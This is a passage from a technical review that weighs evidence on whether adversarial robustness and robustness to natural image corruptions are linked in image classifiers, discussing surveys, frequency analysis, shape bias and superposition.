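The difference in size might explain the weak transfer, since these experiments compare large, visible damage with tiny attacks. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) removed that difference by drawing random changes from within the attacker's budget, 8/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10. They trained the network to classify images correctly under most of these changes instead of all of them.

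One training method applies a set of random changes to each training image and trains the network on the fraction ρ of those changes with the highest loss. If ρ is 1, this is ordinary training on random noise. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the method comes closer to adversarial training.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The third column is the share of test pictures that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of the random changes.

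| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.25% |
| Random noise within the budget | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.08% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

The probabilistically robust network did best on random changes and worst under attack. For nearly nine in ten images, at least 99% of the changes within the budget caused no error, but PGD still almost always found one that did.

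A flat boundary shows how weak the 99% requirement is. A random change within this budget has a standard deviation of about 0.018 in any single direction, so 99% of the changes are harmless even if the boundary is only 0.042 away. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 can move the input up to 1.74 towards the boundary, about 41 times as far.

The gap between "almost all" and "all" also appears in their theory. They study a simple problem with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, and prove that requiring robustness to any fixed share of changes below 100% lowers accuracy by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The loss doesn't vanish if the share is exactly 100%. In high dimensions, most random changes are nearly parallel to the decision boundary, so ignoring even a tiny share of changes can leave out all those that would move an input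 far enough to be misclassified.

Some transfer may still occur when the requirement is strict enough. Robey and colleagues found that making it stricter, by lowering ρ, improved accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy. On MNIST, their method reached 26.0% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with almost zero for ordinary training and 94.5% for adversarial training.

Adversarial training carries over to these small random changes much more reliably. In the table, the PGD-trained network's score on random changes is 98% of its clean accuracy, compared with 84% for the ordinary network. The PGD-trained network comes second overall only because it gets fewer clean pictures right.

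In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of adversarial training with methods designed for random changes, using 229 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. Adversarial training usually gave better results both under attack and on random changes. The other methods kept more clean accuracy but were less robust to attack. The researchers conclude that adversarial training generally also produces robustness to random changes, but that training for random changes does not generally produce robustness to attack.

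This is the best recent support for a one-way link, but it covers only random changes close to the original picture. It doesn't cover fog or low contrast, where Ford and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues both found that adversarial training hurt performance.

Training for random changes needn't help against an attacker, and a still newer method shows why. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate several adversarial examples for each picture and give less weight to those with the highest loss. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, they report that this consistently improves robustness to random changes. The highest-loss examples are rare, so they hardly affect a test with random changes, but they are the ones an attacker looks for.

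### Gaussian noise as a screen for defenses

Even a one-way link can help test defenses. If genuine resistance to attack usually improves accuracy in Gaussian noise, a defense that doesn't improve it is suspect. Ford and colleagues tested several broken ImageNet defenses, including ones that compressed the picture as a JPEG, reduced its number of brightness levels, moved pixels around, removed noise, or randomly resized and padded the picture. All of them had appeared to work only because they hid gradients useful to an attacker, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. By comparison, Gaussian augmentation raised a network's average accuracy on the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C from 40.3% to 67.5%.

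Failing this test is informative because moving a nearly flat decision boundary further from ordinary images must reduce errors in noise. If a designer reports much greater distances to the boundary but no fewer errors in noise, the defense may also have bent the boundary into an unusual shape, but it is more likely to have hidden the gradients that attacks rely on.

This noise test is not conclusive, however. The digit classifier that learned to apply a threshold to each pixel resisted small l-infinity changes but did worse in noise than an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues also knew beforehand that the ImageNet defenses had failed, and they had no robust ImageNet network to compare them with. The only genuine defenses they tested were two adversarially trained networks, a CIFAR-10 network that passed and this MNIST classifier, which failed. Two networks are too few to estimate how often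 the test would reject a good defense.

The result of a screen also depends on which degradations it uses. A screen based on contrast would have rejected the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and one based on average ImageNet-C error would have rejected the network that Amerehi and Healy trained, although both networks had become harder to attack.

Passing a test of robustness to random changes proves much less than failing one. Robey and colleagues' network did very well on random changes but had almost no resistance to PGD. A designer could add Gaussian augmentation to a defense that hides its gradients, and the combination would probably pass without being much safer.

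Amerehi and Healy's second network would be a good candidate for the screen. They trained it with labels that also recorded whether an attack had altered the picture. Its error under PGD, at nearly twice the usual ImageNet budget, fell to 32.7%, six percentage points above its clean error of 26.7%. The improvement may be real, but they tested it only with PGD, so hidden gradients could produce the same result. Its error on ImageNet-C was 66.4%, worse than the ordinary network's 58.1%, but that average includes fog and contrast. Measuring its accuracy in Gaussian noise alone would be a quick first check, and running AutoAttack would be a much stronger second one.

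## Across existing models, do the two scores rise together?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey to compare corruption robustness with adversarial robustness across existing models, found no relationship between them. It rated 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including accuracy, size and three kinds of robustness.

Their corruption score is a model's average accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by its clean accuracy. Their adversarial score uses two attacks, PGD with ten steps and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. Both have an l-infinity budget of 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet. They divide the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy and take the geometric mean of the two results.

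Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same models agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between the corruption and adversarial scores was 0.01, and a value at least that far from zero would arise by chance 84% of the time.

This is odd, because both the corruption score (correlation 0.62) and the adversarial score (0.44) rose with clean accuracy. Two scores that both rise with accuracy usually rise together, so something in this collection of models is probably offsetting that tendency.

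### The recipe that pulls them apart

The correlation differed between smaller groups of models. Among transformers, the two scores rose together. Among convolutional networks trained on the usual ImageNet, one score fell as the other rose, but this pattern did not appear among those trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million pictures.

The group with the negative correlation includes 57 unusual models. In 2021 Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou published three training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which combine modern training techniques but involve no attacks. They differ mainly in length: A1 goes through the training pictures 600 times, A2 300 times and A3 100 times. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks trained with each recipe with ordinary versions of the same networks. They also compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts, and scored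 every model again using AutoAttack:

| Models | Corruption score | Adversarial score, FGSM and PGD | Adversarial score, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ordinary | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same 19 with A1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| The same 19 with A2 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| The same 19 with A3 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 11 ordinary | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 11 adversarially trained | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

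A1 nearly quadruples the adversarial score, while the corruption score falls almost to zero. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes move decision boundaries further from the pictures but make the networks overfit to the kind of pictures they trained on. At face value, A1 is strong evidence against any link, but there are reasons to doubt both of its scores.

The adversarial score fell from 0.47 to 0.05 under AutoAttack, though the adversarially trained models kept their advantage. AutoAttack also seems to have had a smaller budget, probably the usual 4/255, because the adversarially trained models scored higher under it than under the weaker attacks, FGSM and PGD. Any error within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so those attacks must have missed many errors.

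The original scores were so high that they should have raised doubts. SENet-154, a large network, scored 0.69 with the A1 recipe, higher than any of the 11 adversarially trained models. Even if FGSM left all of the clean accuracy, PGD must have left at least 48% of it (0.69 squared), which is hard to believe for a network that never trained on attacks. One possible cause is that the recipes treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, while the attacks used a loss that assumes exactly one right class. The gradient of that loss may be a poor guide to these networks' errors.

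The corruption score for ResNet-50 with A1 looks at least partly like a measurement error. The model classifies 80% of clean images correctly, but its corruption score of 0.05 means that its accuracy on ImageNet-C is about 4%. AlexNet, the much weaker baseline, gets about 19%. ImageNet-C includes mild brightness changes and light JPEG compression, so it would be strange for a good modern network to misclassify nearly all of its images.

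Some models without these recipes have equally strange scores. Seven ordinary networks in the RegNet family score between 0.48 and 0.60 on corruptions, but an eighth, of middling size, scores 0.02. Two models trained on captioned pictures, CLIP-ResNet50 and CLIP-ResNet101, score 0.45 and 0.04. An error in preparing the corrupted pictures for certain models would explain this pattern better than overfitting does. But the 19 networks with A1 also did worse than their ordinary versions on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual pictures, so some of the weakness may be real. Running a few of them on ImageNet-C again would show whether their low scores there come from such an error.

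These 57 models, more than a sixth of the collection, have high adversarial scores and some of the lowest corruption scores. Including them could easily mask a positive correlation among the rest. Hesse and colleagues report that using AutoAttack changed none of their statistically significant conclusions, but this corrects only the adversarial scores. The correlation of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

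### A trade-off and a correlation in the same data

Hesse and colleagues present their result as contradicting two earlier papers. In one, from 2017, Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio argued that convolutional networks rely on surface statistics of their training images instead of higher-level concepts. This reliance could make networks fail under both image degradation and adversarial attack, but a survey of existing models tests that explanation only indirectly.

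The other, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), surveys 55 ImageNet models. It appeared in a journal in 2025. The 2023 version reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture, but Hesse and colleagues describe the study's finding as a positive correlation.

Both descriptions fit the data, depending on which models one compares. Liu and colleagues report corruption robustness as 100 minus the mean corruption error, so AlexNet scores zero and higher is better. They ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 pictures. Here are five of the architectures they trained adversarially:

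| Architecture | Corruption score, ordinary training | Corruption score, adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 30.7 | 24.4 | 46.7% |
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 36.6 | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | 45.6 | 39.3 | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 40.7 | 60.1% |

Adversarial training lowered the corruption score of every architecture here except ViT-B, a transformer. This trade-off agrees with the small drop from 0.66 to 0.62 that Hesse and colleagues found. But among the 19 adversarially trained models with both scores in Liu and colleagues' tables, those that handle corruptions better also tend to resist attack better, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

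The correlation between accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack is close to perfect, but clean accuracy predicts accuracy under attack almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Better architectures and larger models score higher on all three measures, so a buyer who knows a model's clean accuracy would learn little more about its accuracy under attack from a corruption test.

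Comparing models with similar clean accuracy gives mixed results. Adversarially trained versions of two transformers, ViT-B and XCiT-S, classify 73.4% and 73.3% of clean images correctly. ViT-B does better on corruptions (36.6 against 28.5) and under attack (49.7% against 43.1%). But ResNet-152 (72.4% clean accuracy) does worse than XCiT-S on corruptions and better under attack.

Hesse and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores when they applied their own measures to a set of models like Liu and colleagues'. The models range from the old VGG networks to the much newer ConvNeXts. VGG-13 scores 0.37 on corruptions and 0.02 under attack, while ConvNeXt-L scores 0.72 and 0.12. Ordinary progress in network design has improved both scores, which is probably enough to produce the correlation.

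### How the choice of score changes the answer

Nearly all ordinary models score close to zero under AutoAttack at the usual budgets. Hesse and colleagues found an average AutoAttack score of 0.04 (standard deviation 0.03) after excluding the top and bottom tenth of their models. The 30 defended ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench average 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack, a ratio of about 0.64.

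This is a floor effect, meaning the test is too hard to separate most of the models, as with the bottleneck networks described earlier. A rank correlation makes the problem worse because it ignores the size of the differences. A model that improves from 0.03 to 0.04 might pass dozens of ordinary models, while one that improves from 0.1 to 0.6 might pass only a few. The correlation then depends mostly on tiny differences between models that are all easy to fool. The same problem affects any survey that compares adversarial robustness with another property, such as a model's likeness to the brain.

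Hesse and colleagues preferred FGSM and PGD because ordinary models' scores varied so little under AutoAttack. Weaker attacks spread the scores out, but part of that spread comes from how hard each network's errors are for those attacks to find, as A1 shows. The two sets of adversarial scores had a rank correlation of only 0.64.

Using a smaller budget is a better way to keep scores from falling to near zero, because the attack can stay strong. Liu and colleagues searched for the smallest budget that fooled the model on each picture, then plotted accuracy against budget. These curves separate ordinary models that would all score near zero at 4/255. They also show that testing at a single budget can be misleading, even for defended models. A ResNet-152 trained against attacks of 16/255 was less accurate at 4/255 than one trained against attacks of 4/255 (41.0% versus 46.7%), but more accurate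 at 8/255. Liu and colleagues attribute an earlier disagreement over whether transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks to the use of different budgets.

Dividing by clean accuracy also affects how models compare. CLIP-B/32, a model that matches pictures to captions, has a corruption score of 0.64, while the largest ordinary RegNet has 0.60. But CLIP-B/32 gets only 63% of clean pictures right and the RegNet gets 81%, so the ranking reverses when we compare their accuracies on ImageNet-C, which are about 40% and 49%. For the 11 adversarially trained models, the corruption score drops only from 0.66 to 0.62, but accuracy on corrupted pictures falls from about 54% to 46% because clean accuracy fell too. Both measures are valid. The ratio measures how much damage the corruptions do, while accuracy matters to someone who has to use the model on foggy pictures.

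### Mixing two kinds of model

Pooling defended and undefended models can hide a strong correlation. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models trained for robustness. Its main CIFAR-10 table includes 20 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks and two trained to handle corruptions. The table gives each model's accuracy under attack and its average accuracy across the usual 15 corruptions and four new sets of natural images.

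Among the 20 models trained to resist attacks, these two accuracies have a rank correlation of about 0.9. The two models trained to resist corruptions have the highest accuracy on changed pictures, 83.5% and 80.4%, and the lowest under attack, 1.00% and 0.16%. Including these two models lowers the correlation to about 0.4. Three more like them would lower it to about zero, even though the correlation among the original 20 would still be about 0.9.

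So a survey's overall correlation depends heavily on how many models of each kind it includes, and it makes more sense to report the correlation separately for each group. Researchers can also hold the architecture fixed. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compares 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in training, including some adversarially trained with different limits on perturbation size. Even a different activation function, a small component inside the network, can distort such comparisons, according to the paper.

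The public leaderboards also don't show whether the two scores rise together. Croce and colleagues rank models separately for l-infinity attacks, l2 attacks and corruptions, so a model's place on one list doesn't show how it would do on another.

Li and colleagues fitted straight lines relating CIFAR-10 models' clean accuracy to their accuracy on each type of corruption. For adversarially trained models, clean accuracy explained 84% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise, whereas in earlier results for ordinary models it explained none. A Gaussian noise test therefore adds a lot of information beyond clean accuracy for an ordinary model, but much less for an adversarially trained one.

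### Attacking pictures that are already degraded

A camera on a foggy road may face both problems at once. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting each picture and then attacking the corrupted version. For the CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks, robustness on ordinary test pictures predicted robustness on corrupted ones very well. The best-fitting line was

accuracy on attacked corrupted pictures = 0.79 × accuracy on attacked ordinary pictures − 4.16

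with both accuracies in percent. It explained 98% of the variation between models. A model that gets 60% of attacked ordinary pictures right should get about 43% when the pictures are also corrupted.

On average, accuracy under attack fell by 30 percentage points in fog and 32 under altered contrast, but only 9 in Gaussian noise. In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training also reduced ordinary accuracy most on fog and contrast.

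A model by Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli was an exception. It classified 61.0% of attacked pictures correctly, but only about 15% when the pictures also had Gaussian noise, a drop of 46 points. It lost 43 points with impulse noise and 38 with shot noise, compared with average losses of 12 and 8. Some models trained with elaborate data augmentation had a similar but milder problem.

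The 85% figure applies to noisy pictures under attack, not to noisy pictures alone. Still, a model's good AutoAttack score on clean pictures can disappear under noise that barely affects other defended models. The general trend doesn't show this, and anyone deploying a defended model in a noisy setting should test noise and attacks together.

### More data helps mainly with corruptions

The amount of training data is a useful test of whether the two scores must move together, because it varies so much between models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They measured the share of correctly classified pictures that each model got wrong after an alteration, and fitted the line

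share fooled (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training pictures)

Ten times as much data therefore lowers the share by about 3.2 percentage points. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the predicted share falls from about 36% to 23%. Some of this is due to model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

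Despite the title, these results are weak evidence about worst-case adversarial robustness. The six kinds of "attack" were random changes, two kinds of geometric mask, pasted objects, artistic versions of the images and ImageNet-C itself. None used the model's gradients, and Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes. The study is better evidence that data helps with visible, mostly natural damage.

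Surveys that ran gradient-based attacks found a different pattern. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 transformers trained on the standard ImageNet with similar ones trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The ImageNet-21k models had a higher corruption score (0.75 versus 0.69) but a lower adversarial score (0.17 versus 0.21). They also scored lower under AutoAttack (0.05 versus 0.09).

Liu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B's corruption score from 34.3 to 57.5 and Swin-B's from 45.6 to 56.4. Under attack, it helped the ordinary ViT models but hurt the Swin ones. With adversarial training, larger models did better on both measures, as the two ResNets in the table above show.

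They also adversarially trained Swin-B starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k instead of from scratch. Training went faster, but the final accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, at 57.4% compared with 57.3% without the extra data.

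## Do the two kinds of failure share a cause inside the network?

Surveys of existing models can't explain why the two robustness scores rise together or diverge, because the models differ in too many ways. If one property of a network makes it fail on both degraded and attacked images, changing that property alone should change both scores. Researchers have proposed several such properties, but have tested some only by correlation, and few of the experiments measure both kinds of robustness.

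### Coarse and fine patterns

The most developed explanation concerns spatial frequency. Fourier analysis represents a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns that differ in direction, strength and number of stripes. Patterns with a few wide stripes (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and dark, and those with many narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up the fine detail.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied this analysis to the difference between each degraded picture and its clean original. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a much larger share of its energy is at high frequencies. Many kinds of blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low ones.

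A network that learns to ignore high frequencies should do better in noise and blur. But it has to depend more on low frequencies, so fog and reduced contrast should harm it more. Ford and colleagues found roughly this pattern after both adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation.

Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding wave patterns of equal l2 length to the images, one at a time, and recording the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both training methods made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

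This shows that sensitivity to frequency changes along with robustness, but not that it causes the change. A more direct test is to put a filter in front of the network so that it can use only some frequencies. Yin and colleagues did this on ImageNet, where a low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Pictures | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
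|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

Changing only the available frequencies moved all four corruption scores in the expected directions. This is good evidence that frequency causes part of the trade-off. On CIFAR-10 the low-pass filter had similar effects, but the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption.

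Training can avoid this trade-off. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under contrast corruption from 82% to 95% and under fog from 90% to 95%, and also helped with noise. Yin and colleagues had removed its contrast and brightness edits beforehand, so the network was not trained on those corruptions.

Frequency also does not predict some results. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same typical energy as fog at each frequency and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because these make up little of a natural image, but not low frequencies, which make up most of it.

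### Attacks at any frequency

Attacks on ordinary networks use high frequencies heavily, which is one reason several designers proposed JPEG compression as a defense. But these networks are vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can still use the others if a network ignores the high ones.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures without their high frequencies. They compared it with ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and also tested all three on pictures reduced to their very lowest frequencies:

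| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on lowest frequencies only | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass pictures | 92.0% | 45.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 57.8% | 51.7% |

The low-pass network and the adversarially trained one both rely mainly on low frequencies, but only the second resists attack. Attacks on the low-pass network also shifted to low frequencies. Ignoring high frequencies therefore improves accuracy in noise and blur but does not stop an attacker.

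People seem to use a much narrower range of frequencies than networks do. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues had 14 people and 76 networks sort grey, low-contrast pictures into 16 categories. They added noise to one octave (a doubling of frequency) at a time and measured how much noise lowered accuracy to 50%. The less noise this took, the more the person or network depended on that octave.

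People depended on a band one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide. Among the adversarially trained networks, the band's width, its centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise together explained 66% of the variation in adversarial robustness.

The other networks showed no such pattern, perhaps because of a floor effect. The l-infinity budget was 0.1, more than six times the usual ImageNet budget, and most of these networks had little accuracy left under attack.

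Among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider bands and so were less like people. These networks differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so the training probably widened the bands, but that doesn't mean the wider bands made the networks robust. The low contrast of the test pictures may have exaggerated the widening, since adversarial training makes networks worse at low contrast.

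Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrower bands might still make networks more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues later tested whether relying more on the human band would help, in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). They started with networks trained to match human brain scans, some of which resist attack better than ordinary networks. Across these networks and several controls, the share of an attack's energy in the human band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness.

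They then trained new networks on ImageNet, scrambling 30% or 50% of the training pictures at every frequency outside a chosen band. This made the networks depend more on that band. Favouring the human band made them easier to attack, and scrambling more pictures made this worse. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, although it changed the networks' use of frequencies far more than matching brain scans had. Favouring both bands together also lowered robustness. Together, these results show that the correlation of 0.98 was not causal.

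*Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that networks modelled on biology handle fog and contrast changes well because they use a mix of low and middle frequencies. It also links their use of low frequencies to resistance against small attacks. The explanation for fog fits the filter experiments. The explanation for attacks calls for more caution because it rests on comparing different networks, and deliberately changing which frequencies a network uses has had little benefit.

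### Texture, shape and fragile features

A related explanation is that networks recognise objects by texture, while people mostly use shape. Noise and bad weather damage texture, and the attacks that Huang and colleagues examined disturbed texture but left outlines almost unchanged. A network that relied on shape might therefore be more robust to both degradation and attack.

The usual test of shape bias, from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network can therefore score highly by recognising a few shapes and giving answers that match neither cue the rest of the time, as Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*.

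In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues increased networks' shape bias by training them on restyled pictures, and reported that this training also improved robustness. But restyling also changes colour and fine detail, so the result doesn't show that shape bias caused the improvement.

Wolff and colleagues raised a network's shape bias without retraining it, by blurring the test pictures. The network, a large one that matches pictures to captions, started with a shape bias of 0.60, and the score rose as they added more blur. A high score may therefore mean only that the input lacks fine texture. Blurring is also a poor defense, since a white-box attacker can include the blur when computing the gradient.

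Among the 76 networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested, vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks had a stronger shape bias than most, but nearly all the networks without adversarial training did badly under attack. Huang and colleagues argue that adversarial training works by making a network rely on shape. Their evidence is that an adversarially trained network does well on low-frequency pictures, but their low-pass network also did fairly well on these pictures and had no resistance to attack.

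Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in 2019. They argued that networks use features that predict the label, even though a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. To show this, they altered pictures imperceptibly so that a network took them for another class, then labelled them as that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered ones much better than chance.

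The filter experiments show that such invisible features can be useful for classification. Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network on pictures that contained only high frequencies and looked almost blank, and it still reached 50% accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues manipulated the features in the training data, so their experiment is stronger evidence about attacks than a correlation would be. It doesn't show that fog or blur damages the same features. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked for fragile features under natural corruptions. For each channel in the first stage of a ResNet-18, they divided the change in its output by the change in the picture:

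fragility = |change in the channel's output| / |change in the picture|

They then kept either the more fragile or the less fragile half of the channels, set the others to zero, and retrained only a final linear layer on clean pictures. Keeping the less fragile channels consistently reduced the loss of accuracy on corrupted pictures across 15 corruptions.

This experiment shows that fragile channels contribute to corruption errors. But Yang and colleagues scored the channels separately for each corruption and did not test the networks against adversarial attacks. They could test for a shared cause by choosing channels for their stability in fog, then measuring the network's accuracy under PGD.

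### Leaving the data manifold

Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. Researchers call this part the data manifold and often imagine it as a thin surface. A network learns from pictures on the surface, so its answers just off it may be arbitrary. Both noise and attacks usually push a picture off the surface. If this is why both cause errors, training on noise should also help against attacks, because it would teach the network how to handle pictures off the surface.

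Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural photographs lies. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using computer-drawn curves. The network's task was to detect whether a curve crossed itself. In their main experiments, 1,200 numbers determined each curve, and a program could calculate the right answer from its shape. Changing these numbers gives another valid drawing, while changing pixels directly usually doesn't.

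They trained a network on 66 million drawings, each 60 by 60 pixels, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. An l2 attack of only 0.15 on the pixels cut this to 12.86%. When the attacker could change only the 1,200 numbers, accuracy was still 94.8% under the most effective of nine attack sizes. Restricting the attack to the manifold removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors, and the remaining errors tended to involve hard drawings whose curves nearly or barely crossed.

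They then trained a network on drawings with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08. Its accuracy under the same pixel attack was 92.84%, so training on random noise alone removed about 92% of the errors. Ford and colleagues found a far smaller benefit from Gaussian augmentation on photographs.

The half-space formula offers another explanation for this benefit. If a boundary is flat and only 0.15 away, noise at σ = 0.08 crosses it about 3% of the time. Training the network to classify more than 97% of a drawing's noisy copies correctly would then push the boundary beyond the attacker's reach, whether or not leaving the manifold caused the errors. The two explanations are compatible, but the noise experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

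The benefit may also be hard to reproduce on photographs. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the drawings and doubled the attack size to 0.30, which keeps the average change per pixel the same. The noise-trained network then classified 88.52% of the attacked drawings correctly. They expect the method to need even more data as pictures get larger, and photographs often have ambiguous labels. They didn't test fog, blur or occlusion, so their evidence for a shared cause is limited to noise.

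### Too many features in too few dimensions

Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is often a direction in a space with one dimension for each number in a list inside the network. With two numbers, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. The network can still separate the features most of the time, but changing one also changes the apparent strength of others.

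Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference. In one of their examples, three classes share two dimensions:

- Class 1 points along (1, 0).
- Class 2 points along (0, 1).
- Class 3 points along (0.71, −0.71).

The input is the amount of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most. The network multiplies each class's direction by the evidence for that class and adds the results to get a point h. The score for a class is h · v, where v is the class's direction.

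Suppose the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 is 0.5, 0.6 and 0. Then h is (0.5, 0.6), and the network correctly chooses class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.1, h moves to (0.57, 0.53) and the network chooses class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. This happens because class 3's direction points partly towards class 1 and away from class 2, so evidence for class 3 raises class 1's score and lowers class 2's.

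With three dimensions, each class could have its own direction at right angles to the rest, and the same change would affect only the score for class 3. The arrangement matters too. If class 3 pointed along (0.71, 0.71) instead, extra evidence for it would raise the other two scores equally and the attacker would gain nothing. In general, the best small l2 attack changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

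v_i · (v_target − v_source)

where the source is the class the network currently chooses and the target is the one the attacker wants.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of task and found that PGD attacks closely followed the formula. In two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

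The bottleneck experiment described earlier applied the idea to vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Just before the final scores, each network had to squeeze its features into between ten and two dimensions. Average overlap between the ten class directions rose from 0.12 to 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks were PGD with a budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy under attack | Corrupted ÷ clean | Attacked ÷ clean |
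|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Stevinson and colleagues wanted to rule out that a tight bottleneck simply makes a network worse at everything. Only accuracy on corrupted pictures fell along with clean accuracy, so they conclude that vulnerability to attack has a separate, geometric cause.

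The floor effect weakens that inference considerably. The few pictures that the network still classified correctly under attack were probably easy ones, far from any decision boundary, and they would be the last ones a tighter bottleneck caused it to misclassify. The 31.5 points of lost clean accuracy could therefore have come mostly from pictures that the network already misclassified under attack. Accuracy under attack would then hardly change, even if the bottleneck had moved the boundaries closer to every picture.

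The results also count against superposition as the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions hardly need to overlap, yet the attack still made the network misclassify about 85% of the pictures it had classified correctly. As the overlap grew, the share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correct under attack rose slightly instead of falling. Interference in earlier layers may matter more, but this experiment didn't control it.

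The corruption scores don't have this floor problem. Every network kept between 85% and 87% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures, even though the overlap between class directions had increased fivefold. This is fairly good evidence that the overlap doesn't cause fragility to corruptions on average.

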